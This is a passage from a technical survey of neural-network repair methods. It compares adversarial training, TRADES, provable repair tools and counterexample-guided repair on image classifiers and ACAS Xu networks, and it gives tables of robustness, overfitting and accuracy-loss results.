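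| Examples in repair set | PRDNN: held-out | PRDNN: same balls | PRDNN: test images | TRADES: held-out | TRADES: same balls | TRADES: test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.6 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| 100 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 88.2 |
| 200 | 79.8 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 97.0 | 84.0 | 89.9 |
| 500 | 89.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| 1,000 | 92.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 90.8 | 86.8 | 92.1 |

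As the repair set grew, PRDNN did better on held-out examples but worse under attack around the test images. An engineer who measured only the held-out score would have wrongly concluded that adding examples made the network more robust. With 1,000 examples, PRDNN scored slightly higher than TRADES on the held-out examples, but it withstood the fresh attack in none of the balls, while TRADES withstood it in 87 percent.

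The difference between counting inputs and counting balls explains only part of this gap. With 1,000 balls and ten held-out examples in each, a score of 92.2 percent means about 780 errors. Even if each error fell in a different ball, at least 220 balls would have all ten examples correct. The fresh attack broke those balls too, so it must have found failures that the held-out examples missed.

Held-out examples are weak points of the old network, so scores on them can make a repair look better than it is. CARE's results on the convolutional network suggest how large this effect can be. At radius 0.05, CARE corrected none of the listed examples but 27 to 33 percent of the held-out ones. Many of the held-out examples were probably so close to the old decision boundary that almost any change to the weights would have corrected some of them. A held-out score of 30 percent on this network is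 therefore hardly evidence of a repair.

The proofs behind PRDNN and APRNN cover only the listed inputs, not the balls around them. APRNN's defence success rate on the convolutional network fell from 12 percent with 50 examples to 0.2 percent with 1,000, while its efficacy stayed at 100 percent.

Running a provably repaired network on its own repair set is still worthwhile, because it can reveal that the repair failed. When APRNN had 200 examples to fix on the smaller fully connected network, it fixed none of them at any of the three radii, and ordinary accuracy fell by 54 to 66 points. Chi and colleagues note the poor result but do not explain it.

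TRADES also had clear failures. On the convolutional network, its defence success rate was between 50 and 70 percent at radius 0.1 but zero at radius 0.3, where it also corrected almost none of the listed examples. On the smaller fully connected network, it lost 86.8 points of ordinary accuracy in 14 of 15 settings, and in all 14 it withstood the attack on 9.8 percent of the test images. One would expect this from a network that gives the same digit for every image, since it would be right about a tenth of the time and no attack could change its answer. A defence success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the ordinary accuracy.

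### The same tests on photographs and on a safety rule

The gap was wider on CIFAR-10. Chi and colleagues repaired two networks, VGG19 and ResNet18, using five repair set sizes and two radii, 4/255 and 8/255. Across the 20 settings, TRADES corrected between 93.5 and 100 percent of the listed examples and between 86 and 100 percent of the held-out ones, but it withstood the fresh attack in none of the balls. CARE and APRNN also scored zero against the fresh attack in every setting, as did PRDNN wherever it finished within the 10,000-second time limit.

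Adversarial training can work on CIFAR-10 despite these zeros. Croce and Hein tested a published TRADES network, with 84.92 percent ordinary accuracy, at a radius of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255), and it withstood AutoAttack on 53.08 percent of the test images. Its developers had trained it for robustness on a full training set. Chi and colleagues apparently gave TRADES only the repair set, judging by how its running time grew in step with the number of examples, and they kept its default settings. Most likely, 1,000 images or fewer were too few for TRADES to make these networks robust.

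On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes, networks repaired with TRADES withstood the fresh attack in at least 97 percent of the repaired balls, but they lost most of their accuracy on other images. With 500 examples and a radius of 4/255, the accuracy of a ResNet152 fell from 68.2 percent to 3.7 percent, and the network withstood the attack around only 1.3 percent of ordinary test images. A fresh attack limited to the repaired balls would not have revealed this damage.

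TRADES holds almost every repaired ball on Tiny ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10, even at the same radius of 4/255. The reason is not obvious, and Chi and colleagues do not explain it. Without an explanation, both figures are better evidence that the tests can disagree than of how well TRADES repairs photograph classifiers in general.

A safety rule calls for a different measure of side effects. ACAS Xu inputs have no labelled correct answers, so Chi and colleagues replaced drawdown with fidelity drawdown, the share of 5,000 test inputs on which the repaired network's answer differs from the original's. They repaired the 35 networks that violate Rule 2, using 500 violations for each, and tested generalization on another 5,000 violations. The averages are percentages:

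| Method | Listed violations corrected | Held-out violations corrected | Other answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 95.8 | 95.5 | 13.4 |
| PRDNN | 100.0 | 97.3 | 88.8 |
| REASSURE | 100.0 | 92.2 | 85.1 |

PRDNN and REASSURE corrected nearly all the violations but also changed most of the network's other advice. Some of those changes might be harmless, but an avionics engineer could not accept a repair that alters almost nine answers in ten without validating the whole network again. CARE did far better here than on images. Corrections to a sample of violations appear to generalize much more easily with five inputs and a single rule than in an image ball with hundreds of dimensions.

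All these results come from researchers comparing other methods with their own, which scored 100 percent under fresh attack in every repaired ball. They made some choices that favour the other methods, such as trying every eligible layer for PRDNN and APRNN and reporting the best. But their tables omit the unrepaired networks, so it is not always clear whether the repair caused a low defence generalization rate. On the convolutional network, CARE's rate stayed at about 70.6 percent at radius 0.05 whatever the size of the repair set, which suggests that the original network was near that level and that PRDNN reduced it. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the original rate may well have been close to zero.

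### Running every legal input

When the set of possible inputs is small, an engineer can run the repaired network on all of them, so the result doesn't depend on the quality of an attack. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, did this with small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Their transformers have a restricted design so that, once trained, they can be converted into readable Python code.

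One task was to state, for each value in a sequence, how often it occurs. For 3, 3, 5 the correct answer is 2, 2, 1. The 335,922 legal inputs are all the sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. One trained program scored 100 percent on a sampled test set but failed on a sequence of seven 4s. The cause was visible in the code. The program counted the seven 4s correctly, but it had no label for "seven" because no training example had required that answer, so it answered "six".

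Lee and colleagues then ran another network of the same design on all 335,922 inputs in the domain and found that it failed on 42. Each of those 42 inputs contained a value that occurred six or seven times. A uniform random sample of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 about 78 percent of the time. The researchers retrained the network from five random starting points, with 45 percent of the training examples built to have high counts. All five retrained networks answered every input in the domain correctly.

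The same idea backfired on a sorting task with 19,530 legal inputs. The targets were the five sequences made of six copies of one value. Training with 45 percent high-count examples corrected all five in every run, but the total number of failures rose in every run too:

| Training examples | Failures in the five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| 45% high-count | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
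| 30% high-count | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| 30% high-count and other failure cases, keeping distinct ordinary inputs | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |

The 45 percent recipe succeeded on all its targets, but failures across the whole domain more than quadrupled. The increase was clear only from the full count of failures, because overall accuracy fell just slightly, from 99.94 to 99.76 percent. Lee and colleagues think that repeated copies of difficult inputs had displaced distinct ordinary ones from the training data. Their revised mixture produced one network without failures, but they selected it from about 30 exploratory runs, and the other four runs of that recipe still had errors.

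These runs show that the total number of failures can rise even when every target is corrected, in a setting where no attack could have missed a failure. But they were full retraining runs on discrete inputs, so they don't measure how well gradient-based repair protects a perturbation ball.

A solver can sometimes replace enumeration, but it can be slow. On a related counting task, the solver used by Lee and colleagues took about 100 minutes to check inputs of total length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours, so they ran all 279,936 inputs of that length instead. Enumeration is impossible for image networks, and a verifier may also stop without an answer, which neither proves that the repair works nor shows that it fails.

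A proof also covers only the network and the rule given to the solver. For a task that ranks values by frequency, the encoded rule left out how to order ties, so satisfying it would not have shown that the program was correct. The network that runs in practice may also differ from the trained one. One addition model got 90.5 percent of complete answers right during training, but the Python program extracted from it got 14.16 percent right.

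### A checklist for judging a repair

- State the region that the repair is meant to fix, including the radius, and whether any proof covers that region or only the listed inputs.
- Run the repaired network on the repair set, even if the repair came with a proof.
- Attack the repaired network itself around the original clean inputs. Use several kinds of attack, including one without gradients and one that played no part in building the repair set.
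- Report the share of balls that withstand every attack, and give held-out scores separately.
- Repeat the attack around inputs unrelated to the repair, and give the unrepaired network's score for comparison.
- Measure ordinary accuracy and count the answers that changed. Include inputs just outside the region whose correct class is different.
- Run every legal input if there are few enough. Otherwise try a verifier, and report the cases it could not decide separately from those it proved.
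- Test the network in the form in which it will run, and report all the repair attempts, not just the best one.

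## Finding new failures and training on them again

A new attack on a repaired network often finds new failing inputs. The obvious remedy is to add them to the repair set and repair the network again. Adversarial training does this continuously, with a new search before every gradient step. Counterexample-guided repair alternates between completing a repair and searching for an input on which the new network still fails, until a search finds none. Either method can correct a whole perturbation ball, but any failure the search misses stays in the network.

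### Training on the worst input in each ball

Gradient-based repair lowers the loss at a fixed list of inputs. Adversarial training lowers it at the worst input in each ball, wherever that input lies for the current weights. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct classes y₁, …, yₙ, the objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over x′ in B(xᵢ, r) of L(θ, x′, yᵢ) ]

The inner maximization is an attack with the weights held fixed, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. If the largest cross-entropy loss in a ball is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the correct class a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so it is locally robust there.

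To lower this objective, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) replaces each training input with the worst input in its ball and takes a normal gradient step there. Danskin's theorem justifies this step for continuously differentiable functions, because the gradient at a true maximizer gives a direction that reduces the maximum. Neither condition quite holds in practice, because ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere and an attack finds only an approximate maximizer.

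The one-input network from the earlier sections shows why a new search helps. It is wrong at both ends of the ball [−1, 1], and no single step at x = 1 could correct both ends while keeping the score at x = 1.1 below 0, as it should be. Two smaller steps can, if the second uses the new worst input:

| | a₁ | a₂ | c | f(1) | f(−1) | f(1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | −2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
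| Step of 0.2 at x = 1 | −1.85 | −2 | 1.2 | −0.1875 | −0.3 | −0.3725 |
| Step of 0.2 at x = −1 | −1.85 | −1.85 | 1.4 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | −0.1725 |

After the first step, the worst input is x = −1. The gradient there changes a₂, which a gradient at x = 1 cannot do. The step size still matters, because a step of 0.4 at x = 1 followed by one of 0.1 at x = −1 also repairs the whole ball but raises f(1.1) to 0.055, which is wrong.

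### How projected gradient descent finds a bad input

No formula gives the worst input for an image classifier, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD, the same attack that testers run against repaired networks. Each PGD step moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then moves any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes the training procedure, which takes a set number of these steps for each image and then updates the weights using the altered image.

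A common setting for CIFAR-10 is a radius of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. A pixel that starts at its clean value and keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit of 8/255 after four steps. The other six steps let pixels reverse direction if the gradient changes sign. Each step takes about as much computation as a weight update in ordinary training, so the search accounts for most of the running time.

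FGSM, the one-step version, moves the input straight to a corner of the ball. If the loss is linear across the ball, that corner is the worst input in it. The more the loss curves, the less reliable this single step is.

### How TRADES balances accuracy and stability

TRADES changes the loss. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced it, splits the robust error into two parts. The natural error comes from inputs that the network gets wrong before any alteration. The boundary error comes from inputs that it gets right but that lie too close to a decision boundary, so that some altered version in the ball receives another class. The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

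L(θ, x, y) + β · max over x′ in B(x, r) of KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network computes for x, and the KL divergence measures how far one such list is from another. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes finding x′ with a few steps of projected gradient search on the KL term. The user sets β, and a larger value favors stability over accuracy.

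Suppose a two-class network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at x, and 0.6 and 0.4 at x′. It predicts the same class at both, but the KL term is already about 0.31. TRADES therefore starts correcting the network before any input in the ball changes class.

The KL term does not involve the correct class, so a network that gives identical probabilities for every input reduces it to zero. This may have happened in Chi and colleagues' tests, where the small digit network seemed to give the same answer for every image after repair with TRADES.

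### Catastrophic overfitting to a one-step attack

Training with FGSM instead of PGD would remove most of the cost of the search. Wong and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, then attacked the trained networks with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Attack used in training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
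|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Two of the one-step recipes ended with no robustness at all. The collapse takes only a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), and the network still withstands FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, so *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack, not to the data. The paper also reports the same collapse with a different one-step attack. In a repair, the collapse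 would leave failures in the balls the repair was meant to fix, and a test with FGSM would miss them.

Wong and colleagues suspect that the cause is a lack of variety in the training examples. One full step from the clean image moves nearly every pixel by exactly r, so the network never trains on smaller shifts. When they attacked collapsed networks with PGD, the altered images that fooled the networks tended to lie between the clean image and the edge of the ball. A random start adds some of these intermediate inputs to training, but a step of 16/255 pushes every pixel back to the edge, which would explain why training with that step size fails.

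Another explanation is gradient masking. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the network changes so that its gradient no longer points toward adversarial examples. The one-step attack then fails even though adversarial examples still exist. As an early sign of this, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. One proposed remedy is to penalize these abnormal examples. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse and backdoors as two cases of a network overfitting to a trigger.

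*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Pan saved the weights of a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 percent while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 percent. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero, which fits the gradient-masking explanation.

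Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a still-robust running average of recent weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5 percent of its usual level the whole way, but accuracy under PGD dropped by about three-quarters. Gradient descent on that loss therefore did almost nothing to move the weights back toward the robust ones.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Pan combined these resets with a loss that keeps the network's scores on clean and attacked images close together. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Only one of the four runs with resets enabled ever triggered one, so the evidence for resets on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from that run. When Pan repeated it with a threshold of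 ten points instead of eight, the reset came one epoch later and the run collapsed. Pan also found that resets could not make plain FGSM training work, because the running average eventually loses its robustness too.

Pan compared these results with those of a benchmark of 21 methods, 19 of them fast. The benchmark keeps the weights that did best against PGD on held-back images, so even plain FGSM training retains some robustness. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255:

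| Training method | What it changes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | – | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| FGSM, random start | Starting point of the attack | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| N-FGSM | Stronger perturbation, not clipped to the ball | 47.77% | 24.86% |
| GradAlign | Brings the loss gradients at clean and attacked inputs closer | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| Pan's loss with resets | Loss, plus resets to the running average | 50.45% | 27.15% |
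| PGD | Several attack steps | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD, averaged weights | The same, with a running average as the final network | 50.49% | 26.90% |

The random start is less dependable than Wong and colleagues' results suggested, since its CIFAR-10 results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. A method that penalizes abnormal examples did well on CIFAR-10, at 47.4 percent, but averaged 8.7 percent on Tiny ImageNet with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so at least some of its Tiny ImageNet runs probably collapsed. Several fast methods beat plain PGD training, but averaging the weights improves PGD's CIFAR-10 result by six points, which removes their advantage.

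A periodic check with a stronger attack can catch the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped when accuracy dropped suddenly. This produced the early-stopping result in their table. A check that is too weak can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86 percent while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. One of Pan's runs kept a high score under ten-step PGD on held-back images while its robustness on the test set disappeared.

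A verifier can show whether one-step training gives real robustness, at least for small networks. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks with random-start FGSM, a one-step attack, and with PGD, then computed their exact robustness at a radius of 0.1. The share of test images that were provably robust was 96.8 percent with FGSM and 96.7 percent with PGD, so using the faster attack did not reduce robustness at that radius. The computation was too slow to finish at 0.3, the radius used in training.

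### Robust overfitting to the training images

A stronger attack in training does not prevent a slower kind of overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks with PGD and tracked the robust error, the share of images that a network gets wrong under a PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, the robust error on test images reached a low of 43.2 percent soon after the first cut in the step size, at epoch 100. It then climbed to 51.4 percent by the end of training, although the robust error on the training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried:

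| Dataset | Radius | Lowest robust test error | At end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

TRADES also overfits. In Rice and colleagues' run, its robust error rose from 44.1 to 50.6 percent during training. Much of its apparent advantage over PGD training came from early stopping. With the same network and attack, PGD training that stopped early reached 42.3 percent robust error, compared with the 43.4 percent originally reported for TRADES.

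Robust overfitting poses a different problem for repair than catastrophic overfitting does. The network stays robust within the balls in the repair set, so it may still meet a region-wise requirement on them, but it becomes less robust around other inputs. An engineer would notice this only by attacking the network around images that were not used in the repair.

Early stopping was the most effective simple remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the weights that performed best on attacked versions of them. With this method, a smaller CIFAR-10 network had a robust test error of 46.9 percent, close to its lowest error during training, 46.7 percent. Penalties on large weights and two kinds of altered training images did worse, with errors between 48.8 and 55.2 percent at the end of training. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by another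 classifier, did clearly better, at 40.2 percent, though they chose that checkpoint by its test error, which makes the figure somewhat optimistic. Early stopping is harder to use in a repair, because setting aside enough of a 100-image repair set for a reliable check would leave too few images for the repair itself.

Larger networks had a lower robust error but still overfitted. Researchers have since proposed several causes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) attributes the overfitting to the network relying less on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to distinguish a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". Training with only "car" as the label penalizes that higher score, so late in training the network relies less on wheels and more on features unique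 to cars. It also memorizes training images along with their adversarial examples.

Wei and colleagues measured how much the features behind different classes overlapped. In a run of 200 epochs, the overlap grew until epoch 108, when robustness on test images peaked, and had shrunk considerably by the end. This is mainly a correlation, although they also prove a similar effect in a simplified model of the data. Their account also fits the observations that robust overfitting is worse at larger radii and that soft labels, which give some probability to similar classes, reduce it. In earlier work they cite, soft labels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41 to 48 percent.

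*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes robust overfitting as still a central difficulty and lists early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. Pan's table suggests that averaging helps even after early stopping, since every method in it already keeps the best checkpoint. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can also require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, which is consistent with the failure of TRADES on Chi and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 repair sets.

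*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that large enough networks can have almost no adversarial training error and still be robust on new data, if the classes are well separated and the data and perturbation radius meet certain conditions. But the proof only establishes that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may not find them.

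### Alternating repair and search

Counterexample-guided repair treats correct answers as constraints instead of averaging errors into a loss. A counterexample is any input in the stated region on which the network violates the requirement. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define a satisfaction function s(θ, x′) that is negative exactly when x′ is a counterexample. For local robustness, it is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The repair problem is

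minimize J(θ) subject to s(θ, x′) ≥ 0 for every x′ in the region

where J measures damage to the network, for example as the training loss or the distance from the original weights. The region contains infinitely many inputs, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. The loop works with a finite list instead:

1. Minimize J(θ) subject to s(θ, x′) ≥ 0 at every counterexample found so far.
2. Search the region for the input with the lowest value of s under the new weights.
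3. If that value is negative, add the input to the list and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

Every repair in step 1 is pointwise and can overfit to its list, but the next search then supplies a counterexample. If the loop stops, and step 1 found a true minimum each time, the result satisfies the whole requirement and minimizes J among the networks that do. (For a local minimum in step 1, the result is a local minimum too.)

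### Whether the loop ends

Nothing in the procedure rules out an endless supply of counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends for some simple models and can run forever in other cases:

| Model and requirement | Search | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, region with flat sides and finitely many corners | Worst counterexample | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, box-shaped region | Worst counterexample | Yes |
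| Neural network, bounded region such as a perturbation ball | Worst counterexample | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded region | Worst counterexample | No |
| Any model | Any counterexample | No |

The positive results also assume that the requirement is linear in the outputs. There is then always a worst counterexample at a corner of the region, and the search can choose it. Each corner can join the list only once, so the loop must eventually end. This limit on running time is too large to be useful, because a ball around a 784-pixel image has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236.

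The argument does not hold for networks with several layers, because the worst input can lie anywhere inside the ball and can move whenever the weights change. It is therefore still unknown whether the loop always ends for ordinary local robustness and for the ACAS Xu rules. The example of an endless loop on an unbounded region does not settle this, because its counterexamples move toward infinity, which they cannot do inside a ball.

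The last row of the table matters in practice because most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues call these early-exit verifiers, and they call a verifier that returns the worst counterexample optimal. In their example of an endless loop, the model has a single parameter θ and computes θ − x. Its output must be at least 0 for every x in [0, 1], and the repair keeps |θ| as small as possible, so the only solution is θ = 1. An optimal verifier finds x = 1 immediately, so one repair is enough. But an early-exit verifier could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on toward 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to correct the latest counterexample, so θ stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends.

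A small safety margin would prevent this stall. If every repair had to make the output at least m at the listed inputs, each new counterexample would lie more than m beyond the last, and the loop would end within about 1/m rounds. Boetius and colleagues used a margin of 0.0001 in most of their experiments, which may partly explain why they saw no endless loops. The same argument would hold for a deep network only if there were also a limit on how steeply the outputs can change during repair.

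### Quick attacks in place of verifiers

In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues repaired an MNIST network to be locally robust at radius 0.03 around 25 images at a time, with 50 such groups. They also repaired 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate Rule 2, a small network that predicts whether two particles will collide, and 50 small networks for looking up database entries. In some runs a verifier did all the searching. In others an attack searched first, and an early-exit verifier took over once the attack found nothing more. One attack was PGD, and the other was SpecAttack, a global search suited to networks with few inputs. The table gives the share of successful repairs, with a time limit of three hours for MNIST and ACAS Xu and one hour for the others:

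| Networks | Optimal verifier | Early-exit verifier | PGD first | SpecAttack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 82% | 100% | – | 100% |
| MNIST | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Database lookup | 92% | 92% | 94% | 90% |
| Particle collision | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% |

The theoretical weakness of early-exit verifiers did not show up in practice. Optimal verifiers often needed fewer rounds on MNIST and ACAS Xu, but each search took so long that early-exit verifiers usually finished sooner. The failures in the table came from time limits or from repairs that could not correct all the listed counterexamples, and none involved an unusually high number of rounds.

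PGD sped up the MNIST repairs considerably. It searched about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier and sometimes found worse violations. Starting with PGD was the fastest option in 70 percent of the MNIST cases, compared with 26 percent for the early-exit verifier alone. SpecAttack was also about ten times faster than the verifier on ACAS Xu, but it sped up the whole repair less because it sometimes led to more rounds or slower final verification.

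These repairs caused few side effects. The median accuracy of the repaired MNIST networks was about 97.4 percent, compared with 97 percent before repair. On ACAS Xu, Boetius and colleagues tested the networks on a grid of over 24 million inputs, excluding the counterexamples. The median repaired network gave the same answer as the original on at least 99.5 percent of them. In Chi and colleagues' tests, PRDNN changed 88.8 percent of the answers. The test inputs differ, but the methods probably also explain part of such a large gap. Boetius and colleagues trained each network to reproduce the original's scores on sampled inputs while correcting the counterexamples.

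### What an empty search proves

If a complete verifier finds no counterexample, none exists, and the repaired network provably meets the requirement throughout the stated region, even though gradient descent produced its weights. This holds for early-exit verifiers too, because they stop early only when they find a counterexample. On MNIST, the proof covers the 25 balls of radius 0.03 in the group. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that requirements this small have no practical relevance and chose them to be able to run many experiments.

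If the loop uses just an attack to search for counterexamples, and the attack finds none, we know only that the network is correct on the listed inputs and that this attack failed in the rest of the region. The region may still contain counterexamples, as the experiments show. On MNIST, the verifier often found more counterexamples after PGD could find none, and the network needed several more repairs. On ACAS Xu, PGD generally found no counterexamples, although all 34 networks violated the rule. A loop that relied on PGD alone would have stopped in the first round and returned a faulty network as repaired.

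Adversarial training does not end with a search for remaining adversarial inputs, so it gives no guarantee, even for the balls around its training inputs. An engineer who needs a guarantee has to run a verifier on the finished network.

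## Solving for a weight change with a guarantee at chosen inputs

Gradient descent changes the weights step by step until the network gets the listed inputs right. A solver instead treats the weight change as an unknown and computes it from the requirement. For a listed input x with correct class y, the repaired network N′ has to satisfy

N′(x)_y − N′(x)_j ≥ m for every other class j

where N′(x)_j is the score of class j and m is a small safety margin. With ten classes, each listed input contributes nine inequalities. The solver finds the smallest weight change that satisfies all of them, or proves that there is none.

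The difficulty depends on which weights may change, and the problem is easy when only the output layer's weights do. The output scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's values, which are constant for a given input, so each score is linear in the weight change. The repair is therefore a linear program, the minimization of a linear quantity under linear inequalities, which solvers can do in polynomial time. To find the smallest change, the program can minimize either the largest absolute change in any single weight or the sum of the absolute changes.

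Some requirements have to be simplified first. Rule 8 for ACAS Xu accepts either of two advisories, and a linear program cannot express an either-or condition. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required, at each point, whichever of the two the original network already favored. This requirement is stricter than the rule, so the solver may find no solution even when a repair that obeys the rule exists.

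### The smallest repair of the one-input network

In the one-input network from the earlier sections,

f(x) = c + a₁·ReLU(x − 0.25) + a₂·ReLU(−x − 0.25)

the parameters c = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = −2 all belong to the output layer. Suppose the repair set again contains only x = 1, where f is −0.5, and we require f(1) to be at least 0.1. The linear program has a single inequality:

Δc + 0.75·Δa₁ ≥ 0.6

The table shows four solutions. Scores should be positive at 1 and −1 and negative at 1.1.

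| What the solver minimizes | c | a₁ | a₂ | f(1) | f(−1) | f(1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change, a₂ left alone | 1.343 | −1.657 | −2 | 0.1 | −0.157 | −0.066 |
| Largest change, a₂ raised too | 1.343 | −1.657 | −1.657 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.066 |
| Sum of changes | 1.6 | −2 | −2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sum of changes, network rescaled | 1 | −1.2 | −2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.02 |

To keep the largest change small, the solver raises c and a₁ by the same amount, 0.343. The first solution is guaranteed to be correct at x = 1, but it is still wrong between −1 and about −0.92. A solved repair can therefore overfit, just as a gradient-based one can. The second solution repairs the whole ball, but the solver's objective does not favor it, because a₂ does not appear in the inequality and any value of a₂ within 0.343 of −2 leaves the largest change the same.

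Minimizing the sum gives a better result here. Raising c by 1 raises f(1) by 1, while raising a₁ by 1 raises it by only 0.75, so the repair with the smallest sum changes only c. This raises f by 0.6 everywhere, which happens to fix the left end too. It also keeps x = 1.1 correct, which no single gradient step at x = 1 could do while repairing both ends.

That success depends on how we write the network. Suppose we double the weights and constants that feed into both ReLUs and halve a₁ and a₂ to −1. The network computes the same function, but the first ReLU now outputs 1.5 at x = 1 instead of 0.75. The smallest change that works is now to a₁, so the solver raises it by 0.4 and leaves c alone. The last row of the table gives the result in the original units, and the error on the left side is the same as before the repair.

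Minimality therefore limits how far the weights move, but it does not select the repair that generalizes best. It also gives the listed input only the required margin, so f(1) is exactly 0.1 in every row. If no margin is required, a minimal repair can leave the correct class tied with a wrong one.

### Accuracy lost to minimal changes

A small weight change can still do a lot of damage. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, trained an MNIST network with 150 hidden units to give arbitrary labels to 100 secret images, called watermarks, which a vendor can use to prove ownership of a network. Goldberger and colleagues then computed the smallest change to the 1,500 output weights that would change the network's label for one or more of these images. This is the same calculation as a pointwise repair, except that any new label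 is acceptable.

The table shows average accuracy on ordinary digits after the change, with the range over different choices of watermarks in brackets.

| Watermarks removed | Minimizing the largest change | Minimizing the sum of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% (86–88) | 94% (56–97) |
| 2 | 79% (76–88) | 90% (56–97) |
| 5 | 59% (47–80) | 86% (51–97) |
| 25 | 9.5% (0.3–41) | – |
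| 100 | 5.1% | – |

For one watermark that Goldberger and colleagues examined closely, minimizing the largest change altered almost all 1,500 weights by about 0.3, while minimizing the sum altered a single weight by about 35. Concentrating the change preserved more accuracy on average but severely reduced it for some watermarks, presumably when the classification of many ordinary digits depended on the altered weight. The second column stops at five because they minimized the sum with a slower verifier instead of a linear program.

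Changing all 100 labels left the network less accurate than random guessing. This test was unusually hard because the network had been deliberately trained on those labels and only the output layer could change. The solved repair of SqueezeNet, which could change other layers, corrected 752 photographs and lowered accuracy by only about five points.

Small changes can also carry over to similar inputs. In one run, a change meant to remove five watermarks removed 80 of the 100, with no significant loss of accuracy.

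### Why hidden layers are harder

A weight in a hidden layer has two effects. It changes the linear function that the network computes within a region, and it moves the borders between regions. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's one-input example, mentioned earlier, the output for positive x is

−ReLU(x) + ReLU(w·x − 1)

with w = 1. The second ReLU is active when x is greater than 1/w, so a larger w makes the function steeper there and also moves the border to the left.

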